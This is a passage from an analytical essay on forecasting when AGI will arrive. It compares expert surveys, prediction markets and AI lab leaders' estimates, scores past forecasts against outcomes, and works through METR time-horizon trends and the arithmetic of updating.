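Answers can also be hard to interpret when the panel itself will judge which outcome occurred. LEAP's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But the panelists had actually predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

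Yarrow Bouchard spotted the problem on the Effective Altruism Forum, and a blogger who writes as titotal worked through its consequences. Suppose a panelist thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

LEAP scored the answers by squared error, which rewards forecasting the expected value, so her best answer was 35%. More worryingly, if a panelist with the same view of her colleagues answered 23%, she would be giving rapid progress only about a 5% chance.

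Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster later said he had misread it. Some panelists probably gave their own probability and others a share of the panel, and nobody can now separate the two kinds of answer.

The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the format, which lets it score forecasts on a matter of judgement, and noted that its main findings rested on many other questions. That is fair, and titotal agreed that the mistake did not undermine the rest of the report. But this was the closest question to whether AI would transform the world by 2030, and the 23% figure can't be read as the probability experts give the rapid scenario.

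Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could unload a dishwasher. Bouchard put the chance of such abilities by 2030 at well under one in a thousand. The institute replied that other people thought the slow scenario had already happened. When people disagree that much about what AI can already do, that disagreement may explain most of the gap between their forecasts.

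Wave 8's AGI question is clearer because it asks for a probability and a year instead of a share of the panel. But a panelist who expects the other members to be slow to accept that AGI has arrived should give a later date than the one she expects for AGI itself.

### One survey, two dates

The most cited older survey dates from October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field, still relied on it in April 2026. The organisers ran another round in 2024 but had not published its results by October 2025. The researchers answered before any of today's AI agents existed, so the survey is now mostly useful as history and for showing how much question wording affects forecasts.

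The survey's two medians, 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, are 69 years apart, and the wording of the questions must account for most of that gap. Different researchers answered the two questions, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers chose at random who saw which questions, and two large random groups should hold nearly the same views on average.

The two answers probably differ because most researchers had no settled date in mind and worked one out on the spot from whatever the question suggested. Someone could defend both answers by arguing that an occupation is more than its tasks. A surgeon also takes responsibility for patients, for example, and the word "occupation" may bring that to mind, but this hardly seems enough to explain a gap of seven decades. Anyone who cites 2047 as the experts' view should be able to explain why they didn't cite 2116. Our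 forecaster's median is less than nine years later than her colleagues', so she can't use a survey whose answers move by 69 years with the wording to determine which of them is right.

The form of the question also affected the answers. The organisers asked some researchers for the probability of a milestone by given years, and others for the years in which the probability would reach given levels. Someone with a definite distribution in mind would describe the same curve either way. The two groups' answers implied different curves, which the AI Futures Project cites as a sign that most experts have not thought much about forecasting AGI.

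Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each researcher supplied only three pairs of a year and a probability. To get a headline date, analysts have to fit a curve to each set of three points and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement.

To see how much the second step can matter, take three people who each think AGI has a constant chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, with medians 5, 30 and 100 years away. The middle median is 30 years, but averaging their three probability curves gives a median of about 22 years. Both are reasonable summaries.

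### Markets, laboratories and safety researchers

Other groups give much earlier dates. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited an aggregate of forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold that put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%. The aggregate is a year old, and because it pools questions with different definitions, it doesn't correspond to any single milestone.

Laboratory leaders' forecasts have moved earlier since then. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI in five to ten years, possibly at the lower end of that range. By October 2026, he expected it in two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, 2026). He sets a high bar for AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could come up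 with general relativity.

His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar, "Minimal AGI", roughly meaning AI that can do the cognitive tasks an ordinary person can. In November 2026, Legg put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at more than 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg (2026), *Shane Legg gives ‘Minimal AGI’ before 2028 a 65% shot*. The two men's dates are compatible because Legg's milestone should come first.

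Leaders have commercial reasons to sound confident, but many of their employees also think something important is close. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies stated that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing that process, which they would be unlikely to do if they only wanted to promote their employers. However, the signatories were self-selected, and the statement gives no date.

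Our forecaster's colleagues probably most resemble safety researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey by AI Digest, whose respondents were mostly close to the AI safety community. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. In April 2026, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates had moved slightly earlier again by the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* in August.

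Short timelines have also spread beyond people who work on AI. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected "AGI-like" systems within a few years. That term is loose enough to include systems that fall far short of LEAP's definition.

| Group or person | When they answered | Milestone | Estimate |
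|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | October 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI meets LEAP's AGI definition | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
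| Metaculus and Manifold combined | December 2025 | AGI, with mixed definitions | 50% by 2030 |
| AI Digest respondents (Epoch AI) | Around the start of 2025 | High-level machine intelligence | Half expected it by 2030, 90% by 2040 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | Provisionally 65% before 2028 |

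Some of the spread in the last column arises because the people with the latest dates mostly answered earlier or had to forecast something harder. But definitions can't explain all of it, since Hassabis's definition requires at least as much ability as LEAP's and his date is about twenty years earlier.

### Who answers, and how carefully

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers. It offered them $50 to take part and kept the invitation vague, so that the replies would not come mainly from people with strong views about AI risk. About 15% responded, which is respectable for a survey of this size. AI Impacts found that people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and that those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than other respondents did. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly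 earlier date.

It is less clear that AI researchers are the right people to ask. Publishing at a leading conference shows that someone can do AI research, but forecasting where the whole field will be in twenty years is a different skill. Only about 10% of the respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that people may go into AI because they are optimistic about its potential, and that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI.

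LEAP covers more professions, so it can be used to check whether people's jobs determine their timelines. In its first three waves, the organisers compared each pair of expert groups on each question about AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. Economists were not reliably more sceptical than computer scientists, nor were people from industry reliably more bullish. This is evidence against our forecaster's theory that her colleagues have short timelines because of where they work, but it is weak, since only 20 of the panel's experts worked for one of the five leading AI companies.

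Another weakness is that respondents put little effort into their answers. The 2023 survey took about 15 minutes, and AGI was only one of its topics. LEAP's surveys are clearly better, since they take a median of 44 minutes and panelists also write down their reasons. But a professor who fills one out has still done far less work on the problem than someone who builds timeline models for a living. More time doesn't guarantee accuracy, either. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that experts' recent forecasts had been too slow and that superforecasters had done worse, while company leaders had been only slightly too fast.

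Katja Grace, who leads the series of surveys that includes the 2023 one, accepts that the answers are rough and inconsistent. She argues that governments must act on some guess about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. This is a good reason to run surveys, but it doesn't establish how much a particular forecaster should move towards their results.

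Surveys are more reliable for tracking changes in opinion than for predicting dates. If the same people answer the same question twice, any distortion from its wording should affect both answers in roughly the same way, so much of it cancels out when we compare them. An AGI date from a single wave still includes that distortion. The rise on the impact scale between LEAP's first and eighth waves is therefore informative, even if nobody is sure what level 8.06 means.

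### Later than some groups, earlier than others

With the constant hazards used earlier, about 6% a year for our forecaster and 21% for her colleagues, she gives AGI a 55% chance of arriving by the end of 2039 and they give it 95%. The LEAP experts' figure was about 20%, including the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The comparison is loose because her milestone requires more ability than LEAP's, and LEAP's adds conditions about price and public availability, but her forecast is clearly earlier than the typical LEAP expert's.

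If someone tells her that all serious people expect AGI by 2030, she can answer that hundreds of well-qualified people expected it later than she does as recently as May 2026. But she can't cite those experts to defend her own date. She should move to a later date if she thinks they are right. If she thinks they are wrong about 2050, she should ask whether her reasons also count against 2038.

Her position in the middle is weak evidence that her estimate is balanced, because the average depends on which groups she counts. The average of 20%, 55% and 95% is 57%, close to her own estimate. If she adds a second group that agrees with her colleagues, such as the safety researchers in the AI Digest survey, the average rises to 66%. If she instead adds another group that agrees with the LEAP experts, it falls to about 48%. Because her choice of groups can change the average this much, she needs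 a better reason for the weight she gives each one, and the most obvious is how accurate its earlier forecasts were.

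## How past forecasts turned out, and how forecasters revised them

Nobody can yet score our forecaster's 20% for AGI by the end of 2030, or her colleagues' 60%. But the groups that forecast AGI have also forecast exam scores, company revenues and a mathematics medal, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. Several well-known forecasters have also publicly changed their AGI dates and explained why, so she can judge how they respond to new evidence.

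### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran for four months in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that participants made individual forecasts, refined them in teams and explained their reasoning in writing. The institute gave prizes for good explanations. For questions whose answers lay decades away, it rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

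Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. One such surprise proves little, since events that a good forecaster rates at 2.3% still happen about one time in 43.

Their forecasts of AGI itself were just as cautious. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and a 20.5% chance that he would by 2050. The experts as a whole gave 3% and 45.5%. The LEAP superforecasters' answers from spring 2026 imply a probability of about 40% by 2047. The people and definitions differ, but superforecasters seem to have roughly doubled their probability of AGI by around 2050 in three and a half years.

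Even that comparison makes the 2022 group look better than it should. In a survey just after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour completely, or an equally deep transformation. Many of them evidently had no settled view, since about 26% gave AGI by 2070 at least even odds in the same survey, while 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years.

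Discussion brought the superforecasters' estimates closer together but, as far as anyone can tell so far, didn't make them more accurate. Their median date for "advanced AI", a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests, was 2060, and the AI specialists' median was 2046. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by 38%, while the spread among the specialists grew by 35%. Forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT came out. The teams had discussed how impressive recent progress was, but some answered that this argument gave too much weight to the recent past.

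### Eighteen months of scored forecasts

Todd scored a wider set of forecasts against what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. The forecasts came from the LEAP panel, researcher surveys, company leaders and his own writing.

| Subject | Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
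| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
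| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

All six forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. Todd had been more bullish than most of the panel on both benchmarks but still missed by a wide margin. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted that progress. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

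Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the new trend and the old one, and progress stayed on the new one. He also treated exponential progress as linear. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a later rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects the later rise to be from 10% to 12% will soon have forecasts that are far too low.

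Company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months arrived in six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for Demis Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years, AGI would arrive in two to nine years. That range starts before the median of our forecaster's colleagues and ends within three years of her own, so even a good record for company leaders leaves most of her disagreement unresolved.

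She should also count the six misses as fewer than six separate failures, because AI progressed faster than expected across the board and that one surprise affected nearly every row. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the formula used earlier for colleagues makes the six equivalent to 6/5, or 1.2, independent errors. Todd, who chose which forecasts to review, had also already argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

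Some forecasts in the review look too high, and others were about right. Todd's median for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which now looks too high. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. A sceptic would have been right to predict this, but wrong to predict slow progress on benchmarks.

### Grading "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project made its AI 2027 scenario easy to score by giving dates and numbers for most of what it described. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assigned each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 the overall pace was about 0.65.

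The results behind that average were very uneven. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs, the best score in the scenario rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Respondents to a separate forecasting survey expected 88% by the end of the year, but the actual figure was 81%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.

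The grade also depends on choices the forecasters made when grading their own work. Coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of one of the group's 2025 model trajectories, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had published, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the overall pace from about 65% to 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered that a worse measure.

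By July 2026 they put the pace at about 75%, and in August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70 to 90%. Some of the rise may be due to the August grading leaving out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, where the result was disappointing. The scenario's least accurate prediction was how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The scenario also had the Chinese government merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but nothing like that seems to have happened.

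Turning a pace into a date takes one division. The scenario, published in April 2025, ran from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. January 2027 was 21 months after publication, and at 65% of the pace those months become

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32,

which leads to December 2027. The end of 2027 moves to the middle of 2029 in the same way. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which pushed the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

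Progress can run at a pace below 1 and still match the group's expectations, because the scenario described what they considered the single most likely course of events, and Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when it appeared. A good grade for 2025 and 2026 also does not show that the later chapters will be accurate. The early chapters mostly extended existing trends, while 2027 depends on AI speeding up its own development enormously. Kokotajlo seems to have weighed the grading accordingly. In August he moved his date for the Automated Coder by just one month to account for it.

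### From benchmark scores to a date for AGI

When AGI arrives depends on how fast AI is improving and how much further it has to go. The forecasts scored so far mainly test estimates of how fast it is improving. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by a decade about when AGI will arrive, because one thinks AI has further to go.

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spelled out such a disagreement with Kokotajlo. Both tracked the time horizon. Greenblatt thought there was a 10 or 15% chance that its growth would speed up sharply before AI could reliably do month-long tasks, and he reported Kokotajlo's figure as about 35%. He also expected the full automation of research engineering to come around two years after AI could reliably do such tasks, a longer gap than Kokotajlo expected. A benchmark score from 2026 is evidence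 about whether growth will speed up, but it provides very little evidence about the length of that gap.

Even a perfect forecast of benchmark results may not describe what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the benchmark time horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks AI completed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

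How much our forecaster should move because FrontierMath reached 94% depends on what she had expected under her later view. Suppose such a score by September 2026 had a 15% chance under the early view and a 5% chance under her later view. The result is three times as likely under the early view, so her odds on that view rise from 0.25 to 0.75, and her probability from 20% to 43%. But if she had always thought that AI could master contest-style mathematics long before it could run a company, she might have given the score a 10% chance under her later view. Her odds would then rise only to 0.375, and her probability to 27%.

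The second answer is tempting in hindsight. If she never wrote down a forecast for FrontierMath, she can't be sure that she expected rapid progress in mathematics, and her colleagues have good reason to doubt it. As the tournament shows, most people who expected AGI late also expected slower progress on benchmarks, so the scores should count somewhat against long timelines.

Hadshar finds little evidence that superforecasters' skill at short-range geopolitical and economic questions carries over to technical subjects or distant dates. Their results on AI questions since then give reason to doubt that it carries over to technical subjects. The people who did better on those questions have no record of forecasting distant dates either.

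### Changes of mind, and what they were about

The press often reports a change in someone's "timeline" without saying which event the person was forecasting. Most of the recent changes concern different events.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development by the start of 2029 | 25% (start of 2025) | 15% (after GPT-5, 2025) |
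| Cotra | Time horizon on software tasks at the end of 2026 | 24 hours (January 2026) | Over 100 hours (March 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | SAR | 50% before 2029 (August 2026) | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 (November 2026) |
| Patel | Superintelligence | At least the better part of a decade away (early 2026) | By 2030 (November 2026) |
| Erdil | Automation of remote work, then "full automation" | About 2045 (2025) | 2040 (November 2026) |

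Thoughtful forecasters do sometimes lengthen their timelines, as Greenblatt did in 2025. At the start of that year, he thought AI might soon complete eight-hour software tasks half the time, according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). After GPT-5 arrived without a large jump, he lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2029, and lowered his probability by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He moved back toward shorter timelines the next year, writing in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that he had expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025 but now expected it to be a decent amount faster.

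In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best AI model would have a time horizon of 24 hours by December, meaning it could do software tasks of that length about half the time. The best model then had a time horizon of five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December, but she went higher in case progress had sped up. Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 came out with a time horizon of about 12 hours, she raised her forecast to over 100 hours, which implies a doubling about every 3.3 months (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She admitted that the measurement was poor, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had also solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. Her forecast concerns software tasks, and converting it into an AGI date requires a view on how different such tasks are from everything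 else people do.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, revised his forecast more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) forecasts that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps in 2027. His main reason is how quickly AI went from failing school math competitions to solving famous open problems. He thinks AI research resembles that kind of mathematics because researchers can test whether an idea works. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still makes the argument he was known for, that models lack basic abilities to learn, and holds that this makes them less productive. But he now expects automated AI researchers to remove such obstacles.

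In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if developers do not slow down. By superintelligence he means AI much better than humans at almost everything. Our forecaster's colleagues, who assume a constant hazard of 21% a year, seem cautious by comparison, though part of the difference arises because his estimate is conditional on no slowdown.

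Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, is still one of the best-known forecasters with long timelines. In 2023 his median estimate for the automation of remote work was 40 years away, in 2025 it was about 20 years away, and his median for full automation is now 2040 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Full automation sounds at least as hard as automating remote work, yet his date for it is more than two decades earlier than the one he gave for remote work in 2023. He gives a 10 to 20% chance that within three years AI will set off a self-sustaining acceleration of AI research without needing more chips. Kokotajlo, his opponent in that debate, thinks this is more likely than not.

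Kokotajlo has both shortened and lengthened his AGI forecast. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, a post from the AI Futures Project, lists his medians from 2018 to January 2026. They fall from 2070, a guess based on a probability he once gave, to 2027 by the end of 2022. In February 2025 he moved his median to 2028, persuaded by Lifland's work on the gaps between benchmarks and real work. He moved it to the end of 2029 that August and to December 2030 in January 2026. The medians are only roughly comparable, since the November 2020 entry refers to a "point of no return" and the 2023 entry to remote jobs.

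He then reversed direction and shortened his timeline. The AI Futures Project explained in April that he had cut his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to four. Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. In August, three methods of estimating when the Automated Coder would arrive gave him nearly the same answer, and he became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three himself, and the group acknowledged that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views.

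Less than three months after this gain in confidence, an outside evaluation of Anthropic suggested that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's boldest, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. All the group's forecasters now expect SAR in 2027, and their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

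In 2021, Lifland's median forecast was 2060, and he discounted his colleagues' views because short timelines attract people to AI safety. The discount was reasonable, but judged by his later forecasts, it left his median decades too late. He moved to 2050 in 2022, after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks, then to 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. He attributes the step to 2035 partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines.

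Much of the November movement also concerns only the automation of AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, revised strongly towards AI fully automating its own research soon, but only moderately towards that automation setting off an explosion in capabilities. Someone whose late AGI date depends on what happens after AI research is automated could accept the first revision in full and change her date very little.

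### How much revision to expect

Under probability theory, a forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. This rule, called conservation of expected evidence, can be used to test whether she is revising honestly. If she expects the evidence to raise her probability on average, she should raise it now.

Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 30% chance and is waiting for a particular sign, such as an AI that runs a research project from start to finish. The sign has a 60% chance of appearing next year if AGI is coming by 2030 and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her chance of seeing it is

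0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.32.

If it appears, her probability rises to 0.18 / 0.32, or 56%. If it doesn't, her probability falls to 0.12 / 0.68, or about 18%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, takes her back to where she started:

0.32 × 0.5625 + 0.68 × 0.1765 ≈ 0.30.

So if she counts the sign as evidence for AGI by 2030, she also has to count its absence as evidence against it. Her estimate would rise 26 points if the sign appeared but fall only 12 if it didn't, because the sign is less likely to appear than not.

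The same arithmetic shows when she should worry about a run of revisions in one direction. Suppose there are five signs of this strength, independent of one another given whether AGI arrives by 2030. There is about a 23% chance that none of them appears, so she could move her forecast later five times in a row without having made a mistake. All five appear only 2.4% of the time, so if she has moved her forecast earlier five times in a row, either something unlikely happened or her initial probability of AGI by 2030 was too low.

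Dates need more care than probabilities, because a forecaster's date can move later every year without her changing her mind. If she thinks AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving at the end of each year, her average arrival date is 20 years away. There is a 95% chance that the year passes without AGI and her average date moves one year later, and a 5% chance that AGI arrives 19 years before her average date. The two balance exactly, since 0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19. Dates that keep moving earlier while AGI has still not arrived are harder to explain as chance.

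Lifland moved his forecast earlier five times between 2021 and April 2025, which by that standard suggests that his first forecast was too late. Erdil's revisions suggest something similar. Neither record is proof. Forecasters respond to the same news, so many of them may have moved earlier together because of one large surprise, and we hear more about those who made dramatic changes. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to the end of 2030 and back again, which looks more like following evidence that changed direction, though a critic could equally call it overreaction both ways.

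Our forecaster can apply the rule to her disagreement with her colleagues. If she stops revising once she reaches their 60%, her final estimate must still average 20% over all the ways things could go, so she has at most a one-in-three chance of reaching 60%. If she thinks there's an even chance that she will agree with them in a year or two, her estimate should already be at least 30%.

Forecasters break the rule most plainly in conversation. The participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* whose estimate followed whoever had spoken last had a median of decades after talking with certain sceptics and of single-digit years after talking with Kokotajlo. Someone who can predict which way a conversation will move their estimate should already have made most of that adjustment. The same goes for Cotra's "again". A forecaster who has underestimated AI several times, and would bet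 on doing so next time, should raise the current forecast until they would no longer take that bet.

### Whether people update asymmetrically

Karthik Tadepalli thinks the revisions of November 2026 show a bias towards early dates. He first published an explainer that largely confirmed the finding of faster progress at Anthropic. After more thought and new evidence, he argued in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) that people were changing their minds too quickly and that their updates were "suspiciously asymmetric". Some of them had written that the news made them feel physically ill.

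A strong reaction doesn't prove bias. If an event has a 4% chance of happening, conservation of expected evidence implies that seeing it happen should shift someone's estimate 24 times as far as seeing it not happen. People rarely post about the months when an unlikely acceleration doesn't occur, and the right revision in those months is too small to notice. People who had shared the AI Futures Project's expectations should have reacted sharply if they trusted the measurement.

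Tadepalli doubts that they should have trusted it so much. He thinks Anthropic's extra computing power for experiments may explain much of the acceleration, and that its staff overstate how much AI helps them. As evidence on the other side, he notes that Google DeepMind caught up in public releases although most observers believed its internal models were weaker, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that better internal AI now decides who leads. He also notes that a survey of OpenAI's researchers implied a much smaller boost from AI than Anthropic's informal polls did. If people who changed their timelines by years after the Anthropic evaluation did not change them at all after these results, his criticism of them is strong, unless they can show they had judged in advance that such results would be uninformative.

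The charge is weaker over a longer period. Greenblatt cut his near-term probability by two fifths after GPT-5. Kokotajlo moved his forecast more than three years later between January 2025 and January 2026, and has since moved it back by about as much. Both had publicly defended short timelines, so changing their forecasts hurt their reputations somewhat. We can't tell whether the large audience that discusses AI online revises its views in the same way, because no one has tracked the same people in it through good and bad news.

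In the newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes nearly the opposite criticism. AI companies had been reporting faster internal progress for months, so many people who changed their minds in November should have done so earlier. Mowshowitz also worries that some then went too far, and puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The two criticisms are compatible. People who ignore a series of small signals will eventually revise their forecasts all at once, when one report becomes too prominent to ignore, and a large, hurried revision can easily overshoot.

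Both complaints apply to sceptics as well. Our forecaster may have moved her date later after GPT-5 because she took it as evidence of the limits of current methods. If she then dismissed the gold medal, FrontierMath and the Anthropic evaluation one at a time, each for its own good reason, she has been updating asymmetrically too. She can check most easily by rereading what she wrote in August 2025 and asking whether she would have accepted evidence of the same quality for shorter timelines.

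## What trends in capability and research speed imply

Much of the shift in AGI forecasts in November 2026 came from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR tracks how long a software task AI can complete, and it has also estimated how much faster Anthropic now improves its models. Both results support the shorter timelines of our forecaster's colleagues, but deriving an AGI forecast from them requires further assumptions that she may reject.

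### How METR measures a time horizon

METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR fits a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a person ten hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

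METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, for example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of *h* and the 99% horizon is *h*/99. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then be 80% reliable on tasks of nearly seven hours, but 99% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

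METR has had to keep adding harder tasks. In January 2026, it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Within weeks the best models could do nearly all of them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which makes the models' horizons hard to measure. For the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) used new, harder tasks. On those with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold each year.

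The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its strongest testers. If so, those tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR's times suggest, and the true growth would be faster. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

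Multiplying task length by the same factor can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth in horizons less impressive than it looked, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, because horizons had already passed 30 minutes by then.

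### From 27 hours to a year of work

A person works about 2,000 hours in a year. To get from 27 hours to 2,000, the horizon must double

log₂(2,000 / 27) ≈ 6.2 times.

At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes about 22 months, until autumn 2028. At seven months per doubling, METR's older estimate, it takes 43 months, until the middle of 2030. The table also gives the dates for shorter and longer horizons.

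| 50% horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2.6 | Autumn 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 20,000 hours (ten years) | 9.5 | Autumn 2029 | Mid-2032 |

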